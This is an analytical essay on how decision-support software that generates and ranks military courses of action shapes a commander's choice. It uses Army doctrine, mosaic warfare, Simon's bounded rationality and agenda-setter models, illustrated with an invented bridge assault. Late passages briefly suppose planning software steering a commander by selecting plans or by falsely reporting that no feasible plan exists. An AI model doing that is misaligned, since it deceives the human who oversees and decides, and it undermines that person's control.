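# Who decides when a machine writes the options: agenda-setting power in military decision support

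## How a military staff produces options and where machines enter

A decision support system is software that gathers information, or proposes and evaluates actions, for the person who formally decides. Several countries are developing such systems to plan military operations. A commander who uses one may face a screen with three plans, each with a map, a list of units and a score, and has to approve one of them. The software composed many plans and discarded all but these three before the commander saw any. These three plans are the menu, and whoever or whatever determined what is on it is the agenda setter, a term from political science for someone who controls which proposals come to a vote. How much discretion does the commander still have, meaning a real ability to change the outcome by their own judgment?

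Human staffs gave commanders lists of options long before software could, and the argument about machines is hard to follow without knowing roughly how staffs produce them.

### What a staff does

Soldiers call a candidate plan a course of action, or COA. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, defines it as "a broad potential solution to an identified problem", but a finished COA is more detailed than that suggests. It includes a sketch showing unit boundaries, suspected enemy positions, routes of advance, objectives and the main effort. A written statement sets out the mission, the phases, the task and purpose of each subordinate unit, the arrangements for artillery, protection and supply, and the main risks. A commander who approves a COA therefore also approves many smaller decisions, most of them made by other people.

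The Army's military decision-making process has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and the production of orders. When a mission arrives, the staff works out how much time it has and sends subordinate units a first warning order. In mission analysis, it studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy and the ground, lists tasks and constraints, and drafts a statement of the problem.

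Two products of mission analysis shape the options that follow. The commander issues planning guidance, which names COAs the staff should look at and rules out any the commander will not accept. The staff also proposes the criteria, and often the weights, by which it will later compare the plans. Barton (2025) explains in *MDMP & Risk* that staffs write the criteria this early to avoid bias, before anyone can skew them towards a favourite plan. The chief of staff, the executive officer or the lead planner normally drafts the criteria, and the commander adjusts and approves them.

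In COA development the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options and allots forces to each, starting from rules of thumb such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack. It then briefs the commander, who can reject every COA and have the staff start again, modify one, or combine parts of several into a new one. Officers play out each remaining COA in a war game, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The staff then compares the COAs against the criteria, often in a table called a decision matrix. The commander approves one and the staff turns it into an order.

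Time also limits the number of options. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to lay out the starting position of a war game, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. War-gaming three courses of action (COAs) at three turns each would take between six and seven and a half hours. When time is very short, the commander can tell the staff to develop a single COA. This leaves the commander with no alternatives to choose from, although the single plan often rests on the commander's own intuition.

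The commander of a human staff has several chances to shape the options before the final choice, but may not make full use of them. At higher echelons, where planners run several efforts at once, the staff may even draft the commander's intent, the short statement of purpose and desired end state, and submit it for approval.

### The five screening tests

Before a COA reaches the commander it has to pass five tests, which the U.S. Army puts as questions:

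- Feasible: are the available resources enough to carry it out?
- Acceptable: is the result worth the cost or risk?
- Suitable: does it solve the problem, legally and ethically?
- Distinguishable: is it significantly different from the other COAs?
- Complete: does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish?

Planners change or drop a course of action (COA) that fails any of the tests. The tests remain current, though the Army later moved the planning process into a new field manual, FM 5-0 (U.S. Army, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*). Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, lists the same five as the doctrinal criteria in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025). Barton (December 2025) likewise expects staffs to reject outright a COA that is not acceptable, feasible or suitable.

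The tests require quite different amounts of judgment. Feasibility is partly arithmetic about fuel, distance and numbers. Acceptability is mostly a view about what a result is worth, so an agenda setter who is more cautious or more reckless than the commander can change which options are offered just by how they apply this test. Whether a plan passes the distinguishability test depends on the other plans under consideration.

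Practice is also looser than doctrine. According to Brender, staffs get into the habit of writing the one COA the commander has ordered and adding "two throwaways". In those cases the commander has decided before the staff begins, whereas the worry about machines is that whoever writes the options shapes the commander's decision. The number of options on a slide is therefore a poor guide to who holds power. Brender thinks the habit is wasteful, because an unchosen plan that could have worked can serve later as a backup or a believable deception.

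### Four operations and an invented bridge

The seven steps mix together four operations that the argument about machines needs to keep separate: generating candidate COAs, pruning them before the commander sees them, ordering those that remain (ranking them and laying them out), and choosing one. Each involves judgment, as an invented mission shows. A battalion must seize a bridge in a river town intact so that a brigade can cross the next day.

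The planners first generate options: an attack down the main road, a night fording upstream, a helicopter assault on the far bank, a daylight boat crossing, and a two-day wait for equipment to build another bridge. Nobody thinks of leaving one road out of the town open and letting the garrison go, perhaps because everyone read "seize" as "fight for". The commander cannot pick that option from the list and has no particular reason to notice that it is missing.

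The planners then narrow the options. They drop the two-day wait because the order said the next day, though an officer who knew that the brigade could wait would have kept it. They also drop the boats as unacceptable because they expect that option to lead to 100 casualties. Both decisions are defensible, but each rests on a view that the commander might not share.

Three plans remain, and the staff has to order them. One scoring method in the U.S. Army guide, relative value, gives the best plan on each criterion 100 points, the worst 0, and the others a score in proportion. The staff then adds up the points, and it can give some criteria more weight than others. With invented estimates for casualties and time, the totals come out like this:

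| Plan | Expected casualties | Hours to secure the bridge | Total, equal weights | Total, casualties count double | Total, time counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road attack | 40 | 4 | 100 | 100 | **200** |
| Night fording | 20 | 14 | 100 | **200** | 100 |
| Helicopter assault | 32 | 7 | **110** | 150 | 180 |

The estimates stay the same throughout, and each plan wins under one of the weightings. A cruder method, which adds up each plan's rank on each criterion, produces a three-way tie. The Army guide warns that such ranking can treat a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty.

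Pruning also affects ordering, because keeping a plan that nobody would choose can change which plan ranks first. Suppose the staff had left the boats on the list as a throwaway, at 100 casualties and nine hours. The boats would then set the bottom of the casualty scale, and the gap between 32 and 40 casualties would shrink from 40 points to 10. Under equal weights, the road attack would come first with 175 points, and the helicopter assault would fall to second with 155.

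Deciding which factors get a column also takes judgment. Army criteria have to be measurable. Brender would leave public sentiment and enemy resolve out of the comparison, arguing that combat operations affect them only indirectly. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, is much more worried about what numbers miss. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, recalls the body counts of the Vietnam War. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and even an honest count could not have measured the enemy's determination. Brender is right that a matrix cannot do much with a factor nobody can score, but the factor still affects the operation. If the townspeople's reaction has no column, the commander has to remember it unprompted.

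The commander then chooses, which also takes judgment. The commander may overrule the score after learning that one company has never forded a river in the dark, or out of distrust for the casualty estimate for the helicopters. How much the commander can do with that knowledge depends on whether the choice is confined to the three plans.

### Mosaic warfare, and command without a staff

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American research institute, makes a detailed proposal for giving the earlier operations to software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, originated the concept and sponsored the report. Mosaic warfare means replacing some large units that do many things, such as destroyers, with more numerous, smaller and cheaper units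 that do one or two things each, and recombining these as the fight goes on. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. The hope is that an enemy who cannot tell what each unit is for will make slower and worse decisions.

A force like that has too many pieces and combinations for a commander and staff to manage by hand. Clark and colleagues also expect jamming to cut off junior commanders, who have no planning staff, from their superiors. They therefore propose a division of labour called human command and machine control.

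The commander first works out an overall approach to the operation and enters task orders through a computer interface. In the simplified version CSBA built for its wargames, a task order gave the task's nature, context, priority, timing, location and risk tolerance. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software identifies the friendly forces in communication, and the commander decides which to make available.

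The software then matches units to tasks much as a ride-sharing service matches drivers to riders, a comparison Clark and colleagues make themselves. It queries each available unit, and the units "bid" on the tasks by returning data on their position, capabilities and condition. Units that are close and well equipped make better bids. In the wargame version, the software worked through the tasks in order of priority and assigned units by this kind of auction. In the full concept, it would also run models and simulations of how the fighting might go. The software then proposes one or more COAs (always three in the wargame version), each with the units, tactics and movements for every task.

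The commander reviews the proposals against strategy and higher guidance and approves one. If none fits, the commander can change the task orders and run the software again. Clark and colleagues concede that repeated runs would reduce the speed the concept is meant to provide. They expect commanders to scrutinise and adjust the machine's recommendations at first, and to accept them more readily as the software builds a track record.

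Compared with the Army's routine, the proposal moves generating, pruning and ordering plans to the software and leaves the commander to exercise judgment over the inputs and the final choice. The inputs matter a good deal, because a commander who withholds the helicopters or assumes a stronger enemy will get different plans. Changing a plan is less direct, though. A commander can tell a human staff to "take the fording from the second plan and the artillery from the first", and the staff has to make it work, but a commander who reruns the software has to guess which change to the orders will produce the plan they have in mind.

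Clark and colleagues argue that, besides saving time, the software could assess combinations exhaustively and find approaches that a human staff would not normally consider, some of which might work because the enemy would not expect them either. In the bridge example, a program might find a better way across than any of the five. If so, the software could widen a commander's real options even if the commander still sees only three. Whether it does depends on what the model counts as a possible move. A search through every combination of units and tactics would still miss the option of leaving the road out of town open if the assigned task was to "seize" the town and the model could not represent a garrison leaving.

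Other designs bring machines in earlier. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose using artificial intelligence at every stage of planning, from mission analysis to the decision on a COA. The three work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state defence research agency. In their architecture, a large language model interprets the operational plan from above, and other software assesses the terrain and predicts what the enemy will do. They note that a wrong prediction of the enemy's plan carries over into the friendly plans that staffs build on it. The architecture is a blueprint, and they acknowledge that there is little public evidence on how complete systems of this kind perform. It would have software estimate the enemy and interpret the mission, tasks that Clark and colleagues reserve for the commander.

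### Two forms of the thesis

The claim that most of the judgment in a decision occurs in this earlier work has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the selection of plans to present settles everything important about the outcome, and the commander's choice among them adds little beyond formal approval. In the weak form, the selection rules out some outcomes and makes others more likely, but the commander keeps a meaningful share of the decision.

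Giving several commanders the same menu could, in principle, test the difference between the strong and weak forms. If the strong form is right, the force's actions should hardly vary, or should vary only in ways that don't affect the agenda setter's aims. If the weak form is right, changing either the commander or the menu should change the result. The bridge example on its own supports only the weak form, since its three plans differ by 20 expected casualties and ten hours, and the commander's choice among them therefore affects the outcome.

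The commander's other powers also count against the strong form. Under human command and machine control, the commander writes the orders from which the software builds the menu, and so partly sets the agenda. The commander can also rerun the software, though players in CSBA's wargames mostly accepted what it offered. Finally, the commander can refuse every plan, but the value of refusing depends largely on what happens next. A staff with a day to spare can start again, while a junior officer under fire, with no staff and a broken radio link, may be left with no plan at all.

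## How much of a decision is made before the final choice

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, criticized theories of decision for taking the list of options for granted. It is clear from his argument why the work before the final choice matters, but how much of the decision that work makes up is still unsettled, and any figure depends heavily on what one counts.

### Options have to be found

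In the economic theory that Simon attacked, a decision maker knows every available option, can work out what each would lead to, and can compare the results on a single scale. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his Nobel lecture, traces his doubts to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and their heads kept disagreeing about how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. In theory, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each activity. They couldn't, because nobody could measure it and because they had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw a place where children could play with adult help.

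Neither man seemed to want the other's budget, but each would presumably have listed different sensible ways to spend the money. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, connects the Milwaukee study with Simon's later insistence on studying the premises of a decision rather than the decision itself. Those premises are the facts and values that someone must supply before reasoning can start.

Simon called his alternative theory bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited knowledge, time and computing power. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) separates all the options open to a person from the smaller set the person considers. An option outside the smaller set plays no part in the decision, however good it is. Finding more options takes time and effort, so people stop before they have found them all. They set a standard for what is good enough, which Simon called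 an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing. For example, a house seller who is content with anything over $15,000 will take $16,000 on Monday without learning that someone would have offered $25,000 on Thursday.

When several things matter, Simon's rule requires an option to be good enough on each of them. This removes the need for weights, which decided the winner in the bridge example, but it can give more power to whoever orders the list. Suppose the commander will accept any plan with fewer than 45 expected casualties that takes less than 15 hours. The road attack (40 casualties, 4 hours), the night fording (20 casualties, 14 hours) and the helicopter assault (32 casualties, 7 hours) all pass, so a commander who stops at the first acceptable plan takes whichever the staff listed first. If the limits are 35 casualties and 12 hours, only the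 helicopter assault passes, and the order no longer matters.

Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A commander who has seen several poor menus of options may therefore approve a plan they would have refused at the start. Fast software could have the opposite effect, since a commander who can get another menu in minutes can be choosier.

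Simon worked out that the house seller should accept an offer only if it is at least as much as the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must accept the one that comes on the last day. That last offer will average $15,000, so the seller should refuse anything lower the day before, and anything below $16,250 the day before that. This calculation requires knowing what offers are likely, and Simon doubted that people usually know this. A commander deciding whether to rerun a planning program has the same difficulty, because the value of another menu depends on plans that nobody has seen yet.

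Some people resist a fixed list. Simon gave students and friends a business problem about a hot-dog stand whose results depended on a very uncertain event, and found them extremely reluctant to stay within the options allowed. They disliked a choice that promised either a large profit or ruin, and tried to invent something safer. Simon described this as crude empiricism, and it shows at most that people look further when they dislike the options they are given. A commander whose list includes a tolerable plan has less reason to look further, and people often overlook options that nobody has shown them.

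### Intelligence, design and choice

Simon also divided deciding into three activities. Intelligence means noticing and defining a situation that calls for a decision; it has nothing to do with spying here. Design means inventing and working out possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one. *Stages of decision making*, a guide to the scheme from the bank UBS, explains that Simon treated these activities as interlinked rather than isolated. For example, a planner who finds that every course of action fails may go back and ask whether the staff has understood the mission.

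In an army staff, mission analysis is mostly what Simon called intelligence, and developing courses of action (COAs) is what he called design. Design includes generating options and most of the pruning. Ranking the options falls between design and choice, because anyone who scores a plan has begun to evaluate it.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) uses "design" broadly, applying it to engineering, medicine, business, architecture and painting, all of which deal with how things might be. The essay *Herbert A. Simon* quotes him as saying that anyone who "devises courses of action" to turn an existing situation into a preferred one is a designer. By that definition, a planning officer is a designer, but a commander who picks from a finished list is not, unless they send it back with changes.

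How someone defines a problem limits the solutions anyone will design for it. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described a study he and his colleague Dearborn had published in 1958. Businessmen read the same case about a company and named its main problems. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation. A team told to fix sales would be unlikely to propose reorganising the factory. The planners in the bridge example made the same kind of mistake when they read "seize" as "fight for" and so never considered letting the garrison leave.

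It therefore matters which of the three activities software takes over. Clark and colleagues leave much of the intelligence work to the commander, whereas Park and colleagues would automate a good part of it along with the design. Under Park and colleagues' approach, a commander could start from a machine's interpretation of the mission and choose among machine-generated options.

Psychologists have also studied the early activities separately. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, a monograph on six years of work at a decision research laboratory, distinguishes problem detection (deciding that a problem exists) from act generation (thinking of things to do about it). It treats both as mental processes that come before the actual decision.

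Experienced commanders often don't compare options at all, which is an objection to treating decisions as choices from a list. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes people who recognise a situation as typical, recall a typical response and test it by imagining how it would go.

### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Organisations cope with bounded rationality partly by dividing work among specialists. Specialists cannot pass on everything they know, so they pass on conclusions. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for cases where someone draws an inference from evidence and communicates the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can decide how far to trust the sender but has little to check the inference against.

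The night fording shows what a single casualty figure can leave out. The commander's table gives it 20 expected casualties, against 32 for the helicopter assault. Suppose the engineers who studied the river thought there was a 75% chance that it would stay low and the battalion would lose 5 soldiers, and a 25% chance that it would rise and the battalion would lose 65. The average is 20, so the table is correct. Suppose also that the helicopter figure is fairly certain. A commander who could not carry on the next day after losing 65 soldiers ought to prefer the helicopters, but the table makes the fording look better. The staff misled no one, but by reducing the river forecast to a single figure, they settled a question about how much risk the battalion should run.

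With a human staff, the commander can ask the engineer how sure they are about the river, and the engineer will probably remember the doubt. Software could do better in one respect, because it can store every reading and simulated battle behind an estimate. A designer could let the commander select the "20" and see the two cases behind it. This helps only if the designer has built the feature and the commander has time to use it for several figures in each of three plans.

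Each stage of automated planning can absorb more uncertainty. In Clark and colleagues' scheme, each bid condenses the state of a unit, and the software then condenses many bids into an assignment of forces. If the software also simulates the fighting, it condenses many possible battles into a forecast. The final score depends on these earlier conclusions, and a commander who looks only at the score may not know which of them rest on weak data.

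Uncertainty about goals can disappear in the same way. Simon found in Milwaukee that when people cannot connect an organisation's real goal to particular actions, they judge decisions by lesser goals that they can connect to actions. He thought the choice of these lesser goals left room for self-interest and the pursuit of power, sometimes subtly. "Hours to secure the bridge" is one such goal. The brigade needs to cross tomorrow, and whether securing the bridge in four hours is better than in seven depends on what else is going on. A planning program with a column for hours will count the shorter time as an advantage unless someone has set it to treat all times before dawn as equally good.

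### Counting the plans removed

The simplest way to measure how much is decided before the final choice is to count the possible plans. If an operation has six tasks, and each can be carried out by any of ten force packages, in any combination, there are 10⁶, or one million, possible plans. The software shows the commander three, and the commander picks one.

Information theory measures this kind of narrowing in bits, where one bit is the amount of choice needed to halve the possibilities. Narrowing a million plans to one takes 19.9 bits, and the commander's choice among the final three accounts for 1.6 of them. The other 18.3 bits, about 92% of the total, came before the commander saw the screen.

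The 92% depends almost entirely on the count of a million possible plans, so it is weaker support than it first appears for the thesis that the important work happens early. Most of those plans may be hopeless, such as ones that send tankers to clear minefields or engineers to fly air patrols. If only twelve were ever serious contenders, the decision among them contained 3.6 bits and the commander made 1.6 of them, or 44%. If instead each force package could leave at any of ten times, every task would have 100 variants and there would be a trillion plans. The commander's share would then fall to 4%, even though the operation is the same and has only been described in finer detail.

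| Plans at the start | Total bits | Commander's share when picking one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 39.9 | 4% |

The 44% figure assumes twelve serious plans, so it leaves out the judgment of which plans are serious. If the software makes that judgment, the figure omits some of the power it is meant to measure. If any competent officer would have chosen the same twelve, leaving it out seems fair. Counting bits cannot show which is the case.

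Bits measure only how far the options have been narrowed, which can happen without any judgment. A program that drew three plans out of a million by lottery would remove as many bits as the best staff choosing three. A rule that no ship can be in two places at once might remove hundreds of thousands of plans, and nobody would call its author powerful. The final 1.6 bits might include the choice between attacking a city and going around it, but that choice counts the same as one between two departure times.

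Simon's 1955 paper gives a related example from chess. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight for each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for clearly good positions and the moves that might lead to them, he could analyse two such positions by examining fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Measured in bits, the possibilities fell from about 80 to under 7, so again roughly 92% of the narrowing came before any close examination. But in chess the same player narrows the options and chooses among them, so no power passes to anyone else. Heavy early narrowing is normal in any complicated decision, including one that a person makes alone, so the important question for a commander is whether it followed standards they share.

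### Measuring what each step contributes

A better measure would be how much each step improves the plan that the commander ends up with. Suppose there are 1,000 workable plans, and their worth to the commander follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If we measure worth in standard deviations from the average plan, about two thirds of the plans lie between −1 and +1, and about one in 740 is above +3.

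The software gives each plan a score. The score tracks the plan's worth to the commander imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.6, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. In symbols:

worth = 0.6 × score + 0.8 × everything else

"Everything else" stands for whatever the commander cares about that the score leaves out, such as the fact that one company has never forded a river in the dark. It varies independently of the score. The 0.8 is set so that the squares of the two numbers add up to one.

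Out of 1,000 plans, the three with the highest scores will average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean score. Only 0.6 of that advantage carries over into worth, so the three plans on the menu are worth, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations more than the mean plan. The commander then picks the one they think is best. If they judge the three correctly, picking the best rather than one at random adds about 0.7, so the chosen plan is worth about 2.5.

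A commander who could evaluate all 1,000 plans perfectly would find one worth 3.2 on average, while a commander choosing the best of three random plans would average 0.85. The software's menu is therefore far better than a random one, but because of the filter, the result is still about 0.7 lower than with a perfect search.

The commander's share of the result depends on the comparison. Crediting the software with 1.8 of the 2.5 standard deviations gives it 72% and the commander 28%. If the commander had approved the top-scored plan, the result would have been about 1.9, so by that standard the commander's judgment adds a little over half a standard deviation, or 22% of the total. If the starting point is the commander choosing from a random menu, the commander accounts for 0.85, or 34%, and the software for the rest. No single share is correct, because the two parts work together, but all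 three exceed the 16% that counting bits would give the commander for 1,000 plans.

The bigger lesson comes from changing the correlation:

| Correlation of score with worth | Average plan on the menu | Top-scored plan | Plan the commander picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The bit count is the same in every row, but the value the commander adds depends on the correlation. When the correlation is near 0, the menu is effectively random, so all the value comes from the commander, though the chosen plan is still mediocre. When it is near 1, the top-scored plan is the one the commander would have chosen after examining all 1,000, so reading the other two adds nothing.

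A commander may contribute little either because the software has taken over the decision or because it has predicted the commander's wishes so well that nothing needs correcting. The commander in the bottom row, for example, adds no value but gets exactly what they want. The commander's share of the work is therefore an unreliable measure of their control.

The correlation is probably below 1. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that people can make a hard problem manageable by looking for either the best answer in a simplified world or a good enough answer in a more realistic one. He had once helped design a rule for scheduling a factory's production. The team assumed that all costs followed a particular kind of curve, which let them calculate the best schedule under that assumption. In the real factory, that schedule was at most satisfactory. Simon didn't think either approach was better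 in general. Software that ranks 1,000 battle plans by simulation takes the first approach, and the gap between its simplified world and the real one lowers the correlation.

The 0.6 is only an assumption. To estimate the real figure, someone would have to ask commanders to judge a large sample of plans, including ones the software rejected, and compare their judgments with the scores. Judging only the plans that reach the menu would not be enough, because those all have high scores and provide little evidence of how the software treats the rest.

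The calculation also favours the commander by assuming that they judge the three plans perfectly, which an officer with ten minutes and a summary screen will not do. If their assessment of the plans correlates at only 0.5 with the plans' real worth, their choice adds about 0.35 instead of 0.7. If the correlation is below about 0.2, they would do better to approve the top-scored plan than to rely on their own judgement. A commander in a hurry might therefore be right to defer to the software, even though its score is far from perfect.

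The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 plans include everything worth considering. It covers pruning and ordering, but not generation, so even the "perfect" search would miss an idea that the software cannot represent, such as leaving a road open for the garrison. Finally, it assumes that the score was honestly designed to serve the commander, whereas a strategic agenda setter might choose the three plans to steer the result.

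A longer menu leaves more to the final choice. Showing the top ten plans instead of the top three lowers the average worth of the menu from 1.8 to 1.6, because the extra plans have lower scores. But it raises the worth of the commander's pick from 2.5 to roughly 2.9, provided that they can judge ten plans as well as three. It is doubtful that a tired officer could do so at night, which is presumably one reason for keeping menus short. Still, a designer who judged menus by the average quality of their plans would choose the shorter menu even when the longer one would serve the commander better.

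### Whether more options mean more freedom

A commander might value having a choice for its own sake, apart from the quality of the plan at the end. Economists have tried to measure this directly. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how one could rank menus by the freedom they offer, and proposed three conditions:

- No choice: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, however good the option is.
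- Added option: a menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they imply that the only consistent way to rank menus is to count their options. In the bridge example, the road attack alone and the night fording alone offer equal freedom, by the no-choice condition. They remain equal when the helicopter assault is added to both menus, by independence. Swapping one plan at a time in this way shows that all menus of two are equal. The road attack and the fording together offer more freedom than the road attack alone, by the added-option condition. Adding the helicopter assault to both menus preserves that ranking, again by independence, so the menu of three offers more freedom than a menu of two. The same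 steps work for menus of any size.

The number of options seems a poor measure of a commander's freedom, because by that measure any three options would offer the same freedom, whoever wrote them. Brender's "two throwaways", the plans that staffs add to make up the numbers, would count as much as serious plans. The boat crossing, at 100 expected casualties, would count as much as the helicopter assault. Someone could object that freedom includes the freedom to choose badly, which is a serious argument in some areas of life. It is less persuasive for a commander, because a plan that no sensible judgment would pick adds little to their discretion.

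Near-duplicates are a problem for measuring freedom by counting options, even when every plan is good. A menu containing only a fording at ten o'clock and a menu containing only the helicopter assault offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. If a fording at half past ten is added to both, independence requires that they still offer equal freedom. But the first menu now offers a choice between fording and fording slightly later, while the second offers a choice between a river crossing and an air assault. Anyone who thinks the second offers more freedom has to give up independence when options resemble each other, and therefore has to give up simple counting too.

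If a commander's choice isn't measured by counting plans, it has to be measured by how different the plans are, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Two plans may use separate routes and units but kill the same number of townspeople. A tactician would call them different, and a political adviser might call them the same. An agenda setter who decides what counts as different therefore has some influence over how much choice the commander gets, even if the number of plans is fixed.

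The value calculation gives a rough idea of how much is lost when plans are similar. It assumed that whatever the score misses varies independently from plan to plan. But the top-ranked plans may well have much in common, for example if all three depend on the same helicopters or the same guess about the river. If the parts the score misses correlate at 0.75 across the three plans, the plans differ half as much in those parts, and the commander's choice adds a little under 0.4 instead of 0.7. If the plans are identical, the choice adds nothing. The commander would be better off with a more varied menu, even one with lower scores, as long as the average value of its plans fell by less than about 0.3.

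The U.S. Army requires courses of action to be distinguishable from one another, which guards against options that are too similar, at least when staffs apply the test seriously. Software that picks the three highest-scoring plans will not ensure that they differ unless its designers build in a similar test.

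## Agenda-control models and the single commander

A planning program that scores plans poorly can accidentally keep good ones from a commander. Political scientists have mostly worried about an agenda setter who deliberately picks the options to get a particular result. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power", a line still quoted in Mallinson's (2024) lecture slides on public policy. Schattschneider's article *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) had listed the formation of alternatives among the devices for winning power, along with elections and majority rule.

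Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people exercise power both by winning arguments over decisions and by keeping matters from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the second of these nondecision-making, the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. John Kingdon later separated setting an agenda, the list of subjects that officials take seriously, from specifying the alternatives for each subject. Under Clark and colleagues' human command and machine control, the commander sets the agenda in Kingdon's sense by writing the tasks. The software specifies the alternatives, so formal theorists would call it the agenda setter.

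How much this power is worth depends largely on what the chooser can do instead.

### The setter model on a scale of risk

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of agenda control around local budgets. The agenda setter, a school board or public bureau, proposes a level of spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's spending or none at all. The law usually fixes the fallback, so the setter cannot change it. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, no uncertainty and a setter who knows what the voters want.

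With one chooser, the model is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a single number measures the risk an operation runs, from 0 to 100. The commander's ideal is 40. If no plan goes ahead, the force stays where it is, which carries a risk of 10 and achieves little. The setter would like 80. Suppose also that the commander dislikes a plan in proportion to its distance from the ideal:

commander's loss = |risk − 40|

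The fallback has a loss of 30, so the commander will accept any plan with a loss of 30 or less, which means any risk from 10 to 70. The setter offers 70, the closest acceptable plan to 80. The commander approves it and is no better off than if nobody had planned anything. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. A nervous setter could offer 69.)

When the fallback lies below the commander's ideal, the highest acceptable risk is twice the ideal minus the fallback. Each point of improvement in the fallback therefore takes a point off what the setter can get:

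| Fallback | Highest risk the commander accepts | Offer from a setter who wants 80 | Offer from a setter who wants 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A setter who roughly agrees with the commander does little harm even when the fallback is terrible. The exact limits hold only if the commander considers too much risk as bad as too little. If the commander minds each point of excess risk twice as much as each point of shortfall, the limit with a fallback of 10 falls from 70 to 55.

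In Romer and Rosenthal's own example, a highway department wants to build a new bridge, and construction would destroy the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the bigger a replacement voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would make the best size for the new bridge independent of the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that every one of them would like to shrink. The model also implies that voters can do better when the setter may levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them without service. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their spending from zero, would restrain agencies. A planning program that discarded the standing plan whenever it began a new run could put a commander in a position similar to the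 voters'.

A commander's easiest protection may therefore be a mediocre plan of their own. If two officers with a map sketch a cautious operation at a risk of 30, the most the setter can get falls from 70 to 50, even if nobody carries out the plan.

The right to ask for another offer helps the commander only if something changes between the offers. Suppose the commander may refuse once and see a second proposal before the fallback takes effect. The second proposal will be 70, which the commander likes no better than the fallback, so waiting gains nothing and the setter can offer 70 the first time. Simon's house seller gained from waiting because the offers came at random, whereas the commander faces the same well-informed setter each time.

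### Closed rules, open rules and gatekeeping

The offer of 70 works because the commander can only accept or reject it, an arrangement legislatures call a closed rule. Under an open rule, the commander could also amend the offer. The commander would then change any offer to 40, so the setter's preferences would no longer affect the result.

The U.S. Army's routine is close to an open rule, since the commander may modify or combine the staff's plans. The rerun option in CSBA's wargames falls between an open and a closed rule, because players could change the orders behind a plan but not the plan itself.

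A closed rule, which bars amendments, can be defended on reasonable grounds. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision Making and Standing Committees*, treat legislative committees as specialists who spend time and effort finding out what a policy would do. Committee members have less reason to do that work if the full chamber will use their findings to amend every bill to its own taste. The chamber may do better by giving up amendments and accepting some bias in return for expertise. The argument could apply to a human staff whose commander routinely discards its plans. It is much weaker for a program, which will search just as thoroughly after the commander overrides it.

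Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to using an open rule. A voter can cross out one budget figure and write in another, but a battle plan has many connected parts, and delaying one company may expose another. To turn a plan at 70 into a plan at 40, someone has to work out the details of the new plan. A commander without the time or tools to do this is in practice under a closed rule, even if formally allowed to amend the plan.

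Setters can also decline to offer anything. Political scientists call this gatekeeping, and it works even under an open rule. Suppose a cautious setter's ideal is 20 and the fallback is still 10. If the setter offers any plan, the commander will amend it to 40, which is 20 points from the setter's ideal. If it offers none, the result is 10, which is only 10 points away. The setter therefore offers nothing, though the commander would have gained 30 points from a plan. In planning software, gatekeeping might look like a message that no feasible plan exists, and a commander cannot easily tell whether that is true. Army commanders can order a staff to plan, so nobody can keep a whole mission from them this way, but it is much easier to withhold one type of plan, such as one that leaves a road open for a garrison.

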